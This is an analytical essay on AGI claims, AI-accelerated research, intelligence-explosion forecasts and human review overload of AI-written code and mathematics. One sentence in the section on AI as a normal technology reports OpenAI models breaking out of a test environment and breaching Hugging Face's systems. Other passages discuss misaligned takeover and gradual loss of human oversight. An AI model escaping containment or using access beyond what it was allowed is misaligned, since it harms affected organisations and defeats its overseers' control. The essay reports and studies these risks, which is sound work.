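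The best score on the index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI. Starting the calculation in April 2024 gives about 15. Astra scored 167 in one edition of the index, 17 points above GPT-5 after almost 13 months, or about 16 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an edition in which Astra scored 166, which lowers the rate to about 15. Rounding and revisions to the index account for the whole difference between Astra's rate and the trend.

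The index also shows a smaller advance than the ARC-AGI-3 result suggests. Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol 162 points, four fewer than Astra, which is about three and a half months of progress at the usual pace. A model can leap from 7.8% to 62.7% on one test because it has passed the level of skill the test requires, while its general ability rises no faster than before. Astra's scores also varied by field. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering, which matters more for automating AI research, it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1.

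If Astra was AGI, then AGI arrived on schedule and without a visible break in the trend. That is some evidence that people can reach AGI without a capability explosion having started, but it is little evidence about whether one will follow.

### What a few months can show

The uncertainty in the index is large compared with a few months of progress. For o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, Epoch's 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5. If the rate of progress had doubled on the day of Astra's release, from 14 points a year to 28, the best model would have been only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, about the width of that interval. The top score also rises only when a company releases a better model, so two months without one followed by a strong release can look like a stall and then an explosion.

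OpenAI's next release is easy to misread. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after the original. By its own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the new model scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. The gain in score looks modest. The fall in cost is large, but it probably doesn't measure software efficiency, because OpenAI chose the comparison, the cost depends partly on what it decides to charge, and the engineers may have begun the work long before September. If it did, efficiency would have more than tripled in eleven weeks, compared with an improvement of about 1.5 times at the rate Chan and colleagues assume for training, which is a doubling every 4.5 months.

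METR's time horizons also have problems. A system's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons would have seemed to grow faster as models passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, even if the models' underlying ability grew steadily.

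METR published new measurements on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments.

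Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, believes that this gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, people who extrapolate from benchmarks will expect an explosion too early. But the growth may look slow only because staff began delegating harder jobs.

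### An acceleration that began before Astra

The best evidence of faster progress is an earlier, confidential METR study of a different company, Anthropic. The study, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

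METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times, which is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement that it had found no sustained doubling due to AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

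METR's finding that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled differs from Epoch's straight line partly because METR saw models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's own earlier estimate, made without some of those models, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi observes that the public models alone could be explained by one sudden step at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out. A company that starts behind its rivals can also improve faster than the frontier while it catches up. METR warns that its baseline years may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks could exaggerate the gain.

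Doubling the pace of AI progress would fit two years of progress into one, which is too slow to count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. But AI was probably speeding up AI research well before anyone at OpenAI welcomed the AGI era, and it did so mostly by assisting human researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, whether or not any model is AGI.

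### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, argued a year before Astra that such announcements don't matter much. Their 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and had immediate consequences for every government. They think no level of AI ability is comparable, because none would have sudden effects by itself. A company's announcement that it has built AGI is therefore no help to a business making plans or a regulator deciding what to do.

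The argument rests on their longer essay from the same year, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. The essay separates three stages: inventing new AI methods, making useful products from them, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the building and the work around them. A hospital that has an excellent diagnostic system must still test it, train its doctors and decide who is liable when it is wrong. So even a sudden jump in ability would reach most of society gradually, and institutions would have time to adapt.

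Epoch's experiment supports part of this. A model that meets 65% of the requirements leaves a person to find and fix the other 35%. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why the economic effects lag behind the benchmarks. Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November, wasn't surprised that the models did badly on them.

The same experiment also suggests a weakness in this argument, because adoption may be slow while a system fails at a task and then quick once it succeeds, as it was with Epoch's charts. If many tasks reached that point within a few months of each other, the lag would shrink. Software also spreads more easily than electric motors did, because a company can get the new model through a subscription it already has.

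A stronger reply is that an explosion doesn't require hospitals or factories to adopt the new systems, only the AI companies themselves. These companies can use a model months before its release, have every reason to reorganise around it, and need few permissions. The lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe then protects the rest of the economy from fast change for a while, but it doesn't prevent AI progress from speeding up inside a few laboratories. Some effects don't depend on adoption either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hadn't chosen to deploy the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached its systems.

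They could answer that research has its own slow steps, and that METR's doubling applies to tasks with clear answers. That is fair, and nobody has shown that the doubling carries over to open-ended work. But in late 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, agreeing that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. People who don't consider AGI a milestone can therefore still want warning of rapid progress.

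### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once included a clause about AGI. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and much more later, in return for rights to use OpenAI's technology. Those rights didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to stop a commercial partner from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone.

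It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been irrelevant under that definition, and a system with unremarkable abilities might have met it by selling well.

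The companies changed the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include systems built after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. If these terms had still applied in September 2026, a formal version of Brockman's remark could have ended large payments to Microsoft once the panel confirmed it, without any change in what Astra could do.

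By then the companies had replaced those terms. Under the revision they announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* still mocked AGI's role in the contract on the day Astra came out, but the payments no longer depended on it. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies had tried using a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts before they chose fixed dates.

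Even at its strongest, the clause did not depend on the speed of AI progress. If systems that couldn't pass as AGI had made AI research ten times faster, Microsoft's rights would not have changed. A clause based on speed would have covered that case, but the parties would have needed to agree on a baseline and a way to measure progress. With an estimate as wide as METR's for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times, they could have argued for months over whether progress had doubled.

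## The argument that a century of progress could come in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Institutions designed for slower change would then have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. A contract can use fixed dates to avoid the question of when AGI arrives, but governments have to deal with new technology as it appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, so their argument isn't independent of the Forethought estimates in earlier sections.

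### Research effort

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with AI research effort, which they measure by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies of such a model each year.

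They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. The comparison is a little misleading. AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every eighteen years, so measured by doubling time the ratio is about 80, which is still enormous.

Growth in AI's research contribution hardly affects total research while AI does little of it. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research as people do. If its contribution grows 25-fold a year, AI will contribute about a quarter as much as people after one year and about six times as much after two.

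The figure of 25 is uncertain. One piece of evidence for the tenfold fall in cost is that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in under three years. But a small model that matches an older one on this test may still be worse at research.

### How much research a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation as Chan and colleagues, but they apply it to technology in general. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about thirty times as fast. They set β at 2.4, compared with 1.01 in Chan and colleagues' example, so ideas get harder to find much more quickly than in AI research. The calculation then has three steps:

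1. To make progress ten times as fast straight away, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
2. Ideas now get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up the new speed. Over ten years, that is a factor of 1.4¹⁰, or about 29.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 620.

By one estimate, if research effort rises steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade, to produce a century of progress.

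With these numbers, the returns to research effort, r, are only about 0.3, so technology in general wouldn't accelerate by itself. The argument doesn't depend on that acceleration or on a software feedback loop, because its growth in AI effort is based on existing trends in hardware and efficiency.

The conservative version starts when AI does as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that power shortages then prevent larger training runs and that there is no feedback loop. Efficiency still increases by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the computing power for running models doubles each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold in a decade. (One passage in the paper says ten billionfold, which doesn't match its table.) In their model, this produces more than three hundred years of progress at the old pace.

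So the conservative case assumes that training runs stop growing but total computing power does not. The table applies the same arithmetic to harsher assumptions. The "square-root rule" comes from a footnote in the paper. A model half the size needs half as much compute to run but only a quarter as much to train, because it also needs half the data. Under this rule, a fourfold gain in training efficiency only halves the compute needed to run a model.

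| Assumption once AI matches human researchers | Growth in AI effort per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 25× | about 10¹⁴ |
| Conservative case | 5× | about 10⁷ |
| Conservative case with the square-root rule | 3.2× | about 10⁵ |
| Conservative case with no new hardware | 2.5× | about 9,500 |
| No new hardware and the square-root rule | 1.6× | about 100 |
| *Needed for a century in a decade* | *about 2×* | *about 1,000* |

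The argument can hold even if no new hardware is added, but only if the computing power needed to run models keeps falling fairly quickly. Expecting this may be optimistic, because past efficiency gains came while researchers had increasing computing power for experiments.

### How close this is to AGI

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "AGI" to mean the Expert level in Morris and colleagues' scheme, which is the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Their calculation starts at a slightly different point, when AI systems can together do almost all the mental work in research, and do as much of it as the world's roughly ten million researchers.

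A collection of systems that could do this would be close to Expert AGI, though it might be bad at things research doesn't require, such as calming an angry customer. And Expert AGI wouldn't be enough if it was so expensive that companies could run only a few thousand copies.

The conservative case also shows that overload could happen without a capability explosion. AI effort grows fivefold a year in that case, compared with 25-fold now, so AI progress slows and there is no explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. Technology outside AI still speeds up more than tenfold because AI supplies so many researchers, and institutions could fall too far behind to catch up.

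### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human thought, conversation and learning don't. If every process in society sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. The same pace can be imagined as technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour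 and forty minutes a day.

Lawmaking would face the same problem. A parliament might need five years to study a technology, draft a law, pass it and bring it into force. If technology changed ten times as fast, those five years would bring as much change as fifty years at the old pace. It would be like starting to write rules for computers in 1975, when almost no household owned one, and bringing them into force in 2025. To keep up as well as it does now, the parliament would have to finish in six months.

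Some laws would go out of date more slowly. A law against fraud, for example, doesn't need rewriting every time fraudsters find a new tool. The tenfold speedup is also an average. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect software and mathematics to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, so a government would fall furthest behind in the fastest-moving fields.

Institutions can be slow even when everyone wants them to hurry. During the COVID pandemic, a key American advisory meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. The rule exists so that the public can take part, and dropping it to save time would lose that benefit.

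### What people can't leave to superintelligence

Superintelligent AI could help with many of these decisions if it were aligned, meaning that it pursued the aims people wanted it to. One could therefore argue that people should work only on alignment now and leave everything else until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. For example, if AI will soon be far better at finding drugs, there is less reason to spend heavily on searching by hand today.

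Other problems may arise before superintelligence exists to help solve them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Superintelligence developed later couldn't easily undo this, because the group would control it.

Some opportunities may also close. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons and the use of space, and the last major space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get. Presidents and chief executives also serve for years, so whoever is in office when the explosion starts may make most of the decisions.

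The most convincing example is an agreement between the United States and China to share power and resources after superintelligence. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the total to a 20% chance of having everything, so they could agree to share while neither knows who will win. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has little reason to accept, and even good advice can't restore the uncertainty that made the agreement possible.

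All of this assumes that alignment succeeds. If a misaligned system took over, a space treaty would do little good. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and mostly leave the risk of a takeover to other researchers.

Because they focus on speed, they suggest that starting the explosion earlier could make its fastest period less extreme. If developers found more algorithmic improvements now, fewer would be left for AI to find all at once. Someone who feared only the arrival of AGI would want to delay the start instead. The idea is also risky, because nobody knows how much progress would set off the feedback loop. A safer suggestion is to agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

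### Losing control without an AGI event

People can also lose control through many small decisions, none of which seems important at the time. Amarda Shehu, an AI researcher and the chief AI officer of a large American public university, describes this in *Beyond the AGI Spectacle*. She uses "absorption capacity" to mean the rate at which institutions can take in new AI capabilities, adapt their practices and rules, and still keep meaningful oversight. When AI changes faster than that, an "absorption gap" opens.

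At Shehu's university, AI models change within weeks, budgets are annual, and a new curriculum takes years. By the time staff have written a policy for one model, the supplier has often replaced it. Shehu complains that institutions end up documenting how people use AI instead of deciding how they should use it.

The handover begins with helpful tools. A scheduling assistant first suggests meeting times and later confirms them too. A system that recommends reading to students starts to decide which tasks need staff attention. Each step saves effort, but after several hundred of them nobody can fully explain how the institution reaches some of its decisions.

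Shehu suspects that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect, once they have handed over this much authority. This defines AGI by what people allow a system to decide rather than by what it can do. Under the first section's definitions, she is describing overload without AGI, since a fairly weak system can hold a great deal of authority if nobody checks it. Her evidence is mostly her own experience, and she doesn't measure the mismatch she describes. Still, that mismatch already exists, without an explosion or any agreement that AGI has arrived.

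Economists use a similar term for something different. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses "absorptive capacity" to mean the ability to recognise, adapt and productively use AI. A company that puts a new model into every department within a week has plenty of this capacity, but it may have very little by Shehu's standard, because its managers haven't had time to find out what the model gets wrong. A government programme that helped firms adopt AI faster could therefore widen the gap that worries her.

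In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of a slow handover to the whole of society and describe how it could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, and the winners could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

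Overload contributes to disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' account, because they expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. But disempowerment could also happen without overload. A worker may understand what is happening and still have lost all bargaining power. More time to think would help an overloaded regulator, but it wouldn't give employers a reason to hire that worker.

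Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose influence usually notice and form political movements, which can slow a technology down or change its direction. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect companies and states to weaken it. Jedlička's objection seems strongest when change is slow, because movements take years to build and an explosion might not leave people time to organise. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* similarly links gradual disempowerment to a transition of five to twenty years and a sudden loss of control to one of months.

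### Experiments, factories and permits

Much research has to wait for clinical trials and other experiments, which might prevent a century of progress from happening in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computer simulation could make up for slow progress elsewhere. They also expect AI to get more out of existing data and to design much better experiments.

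The reply about averages supports the argument's arithmetic more than its warning. If most of the century's progress came in pure mathematics, a health ministry would have few extra decisions to make. The warning depends on progress in fields that create weapons, change who holds power or affect many people's lives.

Another version of the equation includes equipment. Labour makes up about 70% of research spending, so thinking has a weight of 0.7 and equipment a weight of 0.3. If the amount of equipment never grows, the required increase in thinking rises from 620-fold to about 7,400-fold, which is still far below ten million. But this version assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If it can't, the conclusion could fail, as it could if extra thinking can't make up for limited computing power in AI research.

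In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable equation, in which each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same amount of speed. A ten-millionfold increase would then make research about 13 times as fast as today. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this equation, especially as it ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The timing weakens the argument further. Research would reach that speed only at the end of the decade, and if effort grew at a steady rate, the average would be about seven times today's speed. That gives seventy years of progress in a decade, not a hundred. A five-year law would still span 35 years of change, so the problem would remain even if progress fell short of a century.

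Supply chains slow down products more than ideas. A new power station or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Regulators would have some of that time to prepare, but much less for a new kind of malicious software, which needs no factory.

Regulation slows technology too, and sometimes this protects people. If a drug needs approval before it can be sold, an overloaded regulator makes patients wait longer for a medicine that may be good. But an overloaded regulator leaves people exposed to the risks of a technology that anyone can use without permission. Governments would also be under pressure to waive approval requirements, because a country that did so could grow much faster than its rivals.

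Diffusion also takes time, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both sides. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching, but robots and factories can't spread that fast, and workers or voters may resist. People who expect rapid change answer that advanced AI could remove obstacles to its own adoption, for example by working out how a company should reorganise to use it. That might shorten the planning, but staff would still have to agree to the plan and learn new jobs.

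Many economists doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, and 80,000 Hours notes that financial market prices don't seem to reflect such growth either. It replies that most economic models treat AI as a tool that helps workers, while models in which machines replace workers tend to produce explosive growth. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI and robots will be able to replace people, rather than what would happen if they did.

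### Could AI speed up institutions?

AI could also help the people who have to make the decisions by summarising evidence, forecasting the effects of a law and finding terms that two governments would both accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build such tools early, and expect AI's overall effect on reasoning to be positive. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

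How much AI helps depends on which parts of a decision it can shorten. Suppose three of the parliament's five years go on research and drafting, and the other two on hearings, votes and preparing officials to enforce the law. If AI reduces the first part to almost nothing, the law still takes two years, during which twenty years' worth of change happens at ten times the old pace. Getting down to six months would mean cutting the hearings and votes as well.

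A parliament could let AI do those too, but people want more from it than speed. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) points out that institutions may learn quickly even when their authority is poorly justified. It defines "collective learning capacity" to include protecting people who raise serious objections, authorising corrections and keeping a workable alternative available. A ministry that let one AI system write its rules and another approve them could keep up with almost any rate of change, but citizens who thought a rule was wrong would have nobody to persuade.

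A slower but safer approach is to use AI for the preparation and leave objections and the final decision to people. Parliaments could also write laws that set a goal and let a regulator update the details each month, with a vote to renew its powers. That would shorten the delay without removing the public's say, as long as the regulator had enough skilled staff to judge the AI's output. Shehu is sympathetic to adaptive regulation like this, but doesn't know how to make it work when the technology changes weekly and the rules change quarterly.

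Governments would also need access to good AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing this means revising security rules, negotiating contracts and training staff, which is also slow. A government that waited for an explosion before starting might get its AI advisers after the most important decisions had been made.

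## Human review of AI-written code and mathematics in 2026

Software companies record who reviewed each code change and how long the review took, so programming is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers can measure whether AI already produces more than people can review. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in one day. Both cases can show whether AI was already overloading people while AGI was in dispute and before any capability explosion had begun.

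### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a team can review 100 pieces of work a week. It has time to spare if 80 arrive each week, but if 160 arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 3,120 after a year. Work that arrives then waits about 31 weeks for review.

Queues slow down before they reach that point, because work arrives unevenly and some pieces take much longer to review than others. In the simplest standard model, arrivals and review times vary at random. If ρ is arrivals divided by capacity, and ρ is below 1, the average number of pieces waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ). The table assumes a 40-hour week.

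| Arrivals per week | Average number waiting or under review | Average time until the review is finished | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 2 working hours | No lasting backlog |
| 95 | 19 | 8 working hours | No lasting backlog |
| 160 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | 3,120 |

Increasing arrivals from 80 to 95 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes each piece take four times as long. Reviewers could therefore feel swamped while still keeping up on average.

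A short burst of work can also cause long delays. If a team that can review 100 pieces a week receives 160 a week for four weeks, it builds up a backlog of 240. Clearing that backlog takes twelve weeks if arrivals then fall to 80 a week, and 48 weeks if they fall only to 95.

Automated checking can remove the backlog. If a program settles half of the 160 pieces by itself, people review only 80. But the program must settle a larger share as output rises. To leave people with 100 or fewer, it must settle 38% of the work when 160 pieces arrive, 69% when 320 arrive and 94% when 1,600 arrive.

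The program also misses some faults. Suppose one piece in twenty has a serious fault, so that four of the 80 pieces the program handles each week are bad. If it catches three, one gets through every week, or 52 a year, and nobody can tell this from the length of the queue.

People can similarly shorten a queue by reading less carefully. A ten-second approval removes a piece of work from the queue just as an hour of study does, so the lack of a backlog doesn't prove that reviewers can check all the work carefully.

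### Twice as many changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it into the main version.

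The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same.

Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate in He et al. is that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. This uncertainty hardly matters to reviewers, who have to check a change regardless of what made it possible.

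The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer doubled. But their ratio includes pull requests that no person reviewed, which became much more common. On the same averages, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before.

The next table applies the reported shares to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 and the 310 that replaced them. The figures are approximate, and a pull request can appear in more than one row.

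| What happened to the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The median length of a change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

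The delays fit the queue model. Among changes that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Overall delays fell anyway because the company let more changes skip this kind of review.

There is also good evidence against a serious overload. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If tired reviewers had been approving a lot of broken code, these numbers should have got worse.

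One explanation is that much of the earlier review was unnecessary. A company loses little if nobody studies a small change to the colour of a button. Another is that the damage takes longer to appear. Code can work for a year and then fail, and if no person has read it, the engineer on duty must first make sense of it during the failure. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss such faults.

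Human reviewers seem to have had more work than they could check to the company's old standard. The company relieved the overload by lowering that standard, with no visible damage in the short run. This case is probably more extreme than what happens elsewhere, because the company set no spending limits on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

### Less review for fleets and newcomers

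Most companies don't publish their code review records, but many projects develop their code in public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and this share stayed level throughout. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused most of it.

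Those people may include the operators of fleets of coding agents. The share of their work reviewed by humans fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, it fell only to 40%, so part of the drop came from new projects joining the sample. Fleet operators' work was also reviewed less than other people's before they had any agents.

Anyone can submit changes to an open-source project, so the amount of work that arrives doesn't depend on how many maintainers (the people who look after the code) are available to check it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% have no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments.

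*On Autopilot?* (2026) examines code changes that people wrote with AI. Of the merged changes, 79% had received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. One would expect the opposite, because a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand how a project works.

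Maintainers may skip a review because they are exhausted, because they trust the author, or because the change is trivial, so missing reviews don't prove that they are overloaded. Research cited by He and colleagues offers stronger evidence of strain. It found that the extra output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, which reduces review capacity as more code arrives. AI-written bug reports could add to the load on the same people, since a maintainer may spend an hour trying to reproduce a fault before finding that it doesn't exist.

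AI reviewers don't always reduce the amount people have to read. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments. Bots save work when they find real faults, but human reviewers also have to check the bots' doubtful comments.

### More code than software

If people are the bottleneck, a big increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

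The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than developers who didn't use AI. New apps became somewhat more common in the four app stores the study covers, but total app use didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at only 0.25, so the two are poor substitutes. The simplest formula with this elasticity shows how strict the limit can be. Let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1, and suppose they matter equally. Output is then

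Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI work (A) rises to 2.8 and human work (H) stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. If A rises to 2.8 and H doubles, output is about 2.3 times the original. The 24% is close to the measured 30%, partly by luck, because the equal weights are only an assumption.

Besides reviewing work, people have to decide what to build, test it with customers and answer their complaints. A company may also publish few releases because it has run out of good ideas rather than because it is overloaded. The app stores suggest another limit, since their customers have only so much attention and programming tools don't increase it.

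These results don't necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues, whose company merged most of its additional changes. A company can merge a change without releasing a product, and this company's records don't measure how much the extra code achieved.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. A family can include a main result, its consequences and other proofs of it, so OpenAI wasn't claiming to have solved 722 separate problems.

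Most results took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. For 372 families, that is roughly 1,100 hours. A mathematician who spent one week reviewing each family would need more than seven years. Many people can share the work, but few of them know any one narrow subject well enough to judge a new proof in it.

OpenAI also released proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, by the repository's count. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly different figure from an OpenAI representative, who said about half the results were released without full verification.

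OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. Fakti credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's November report credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in a day.

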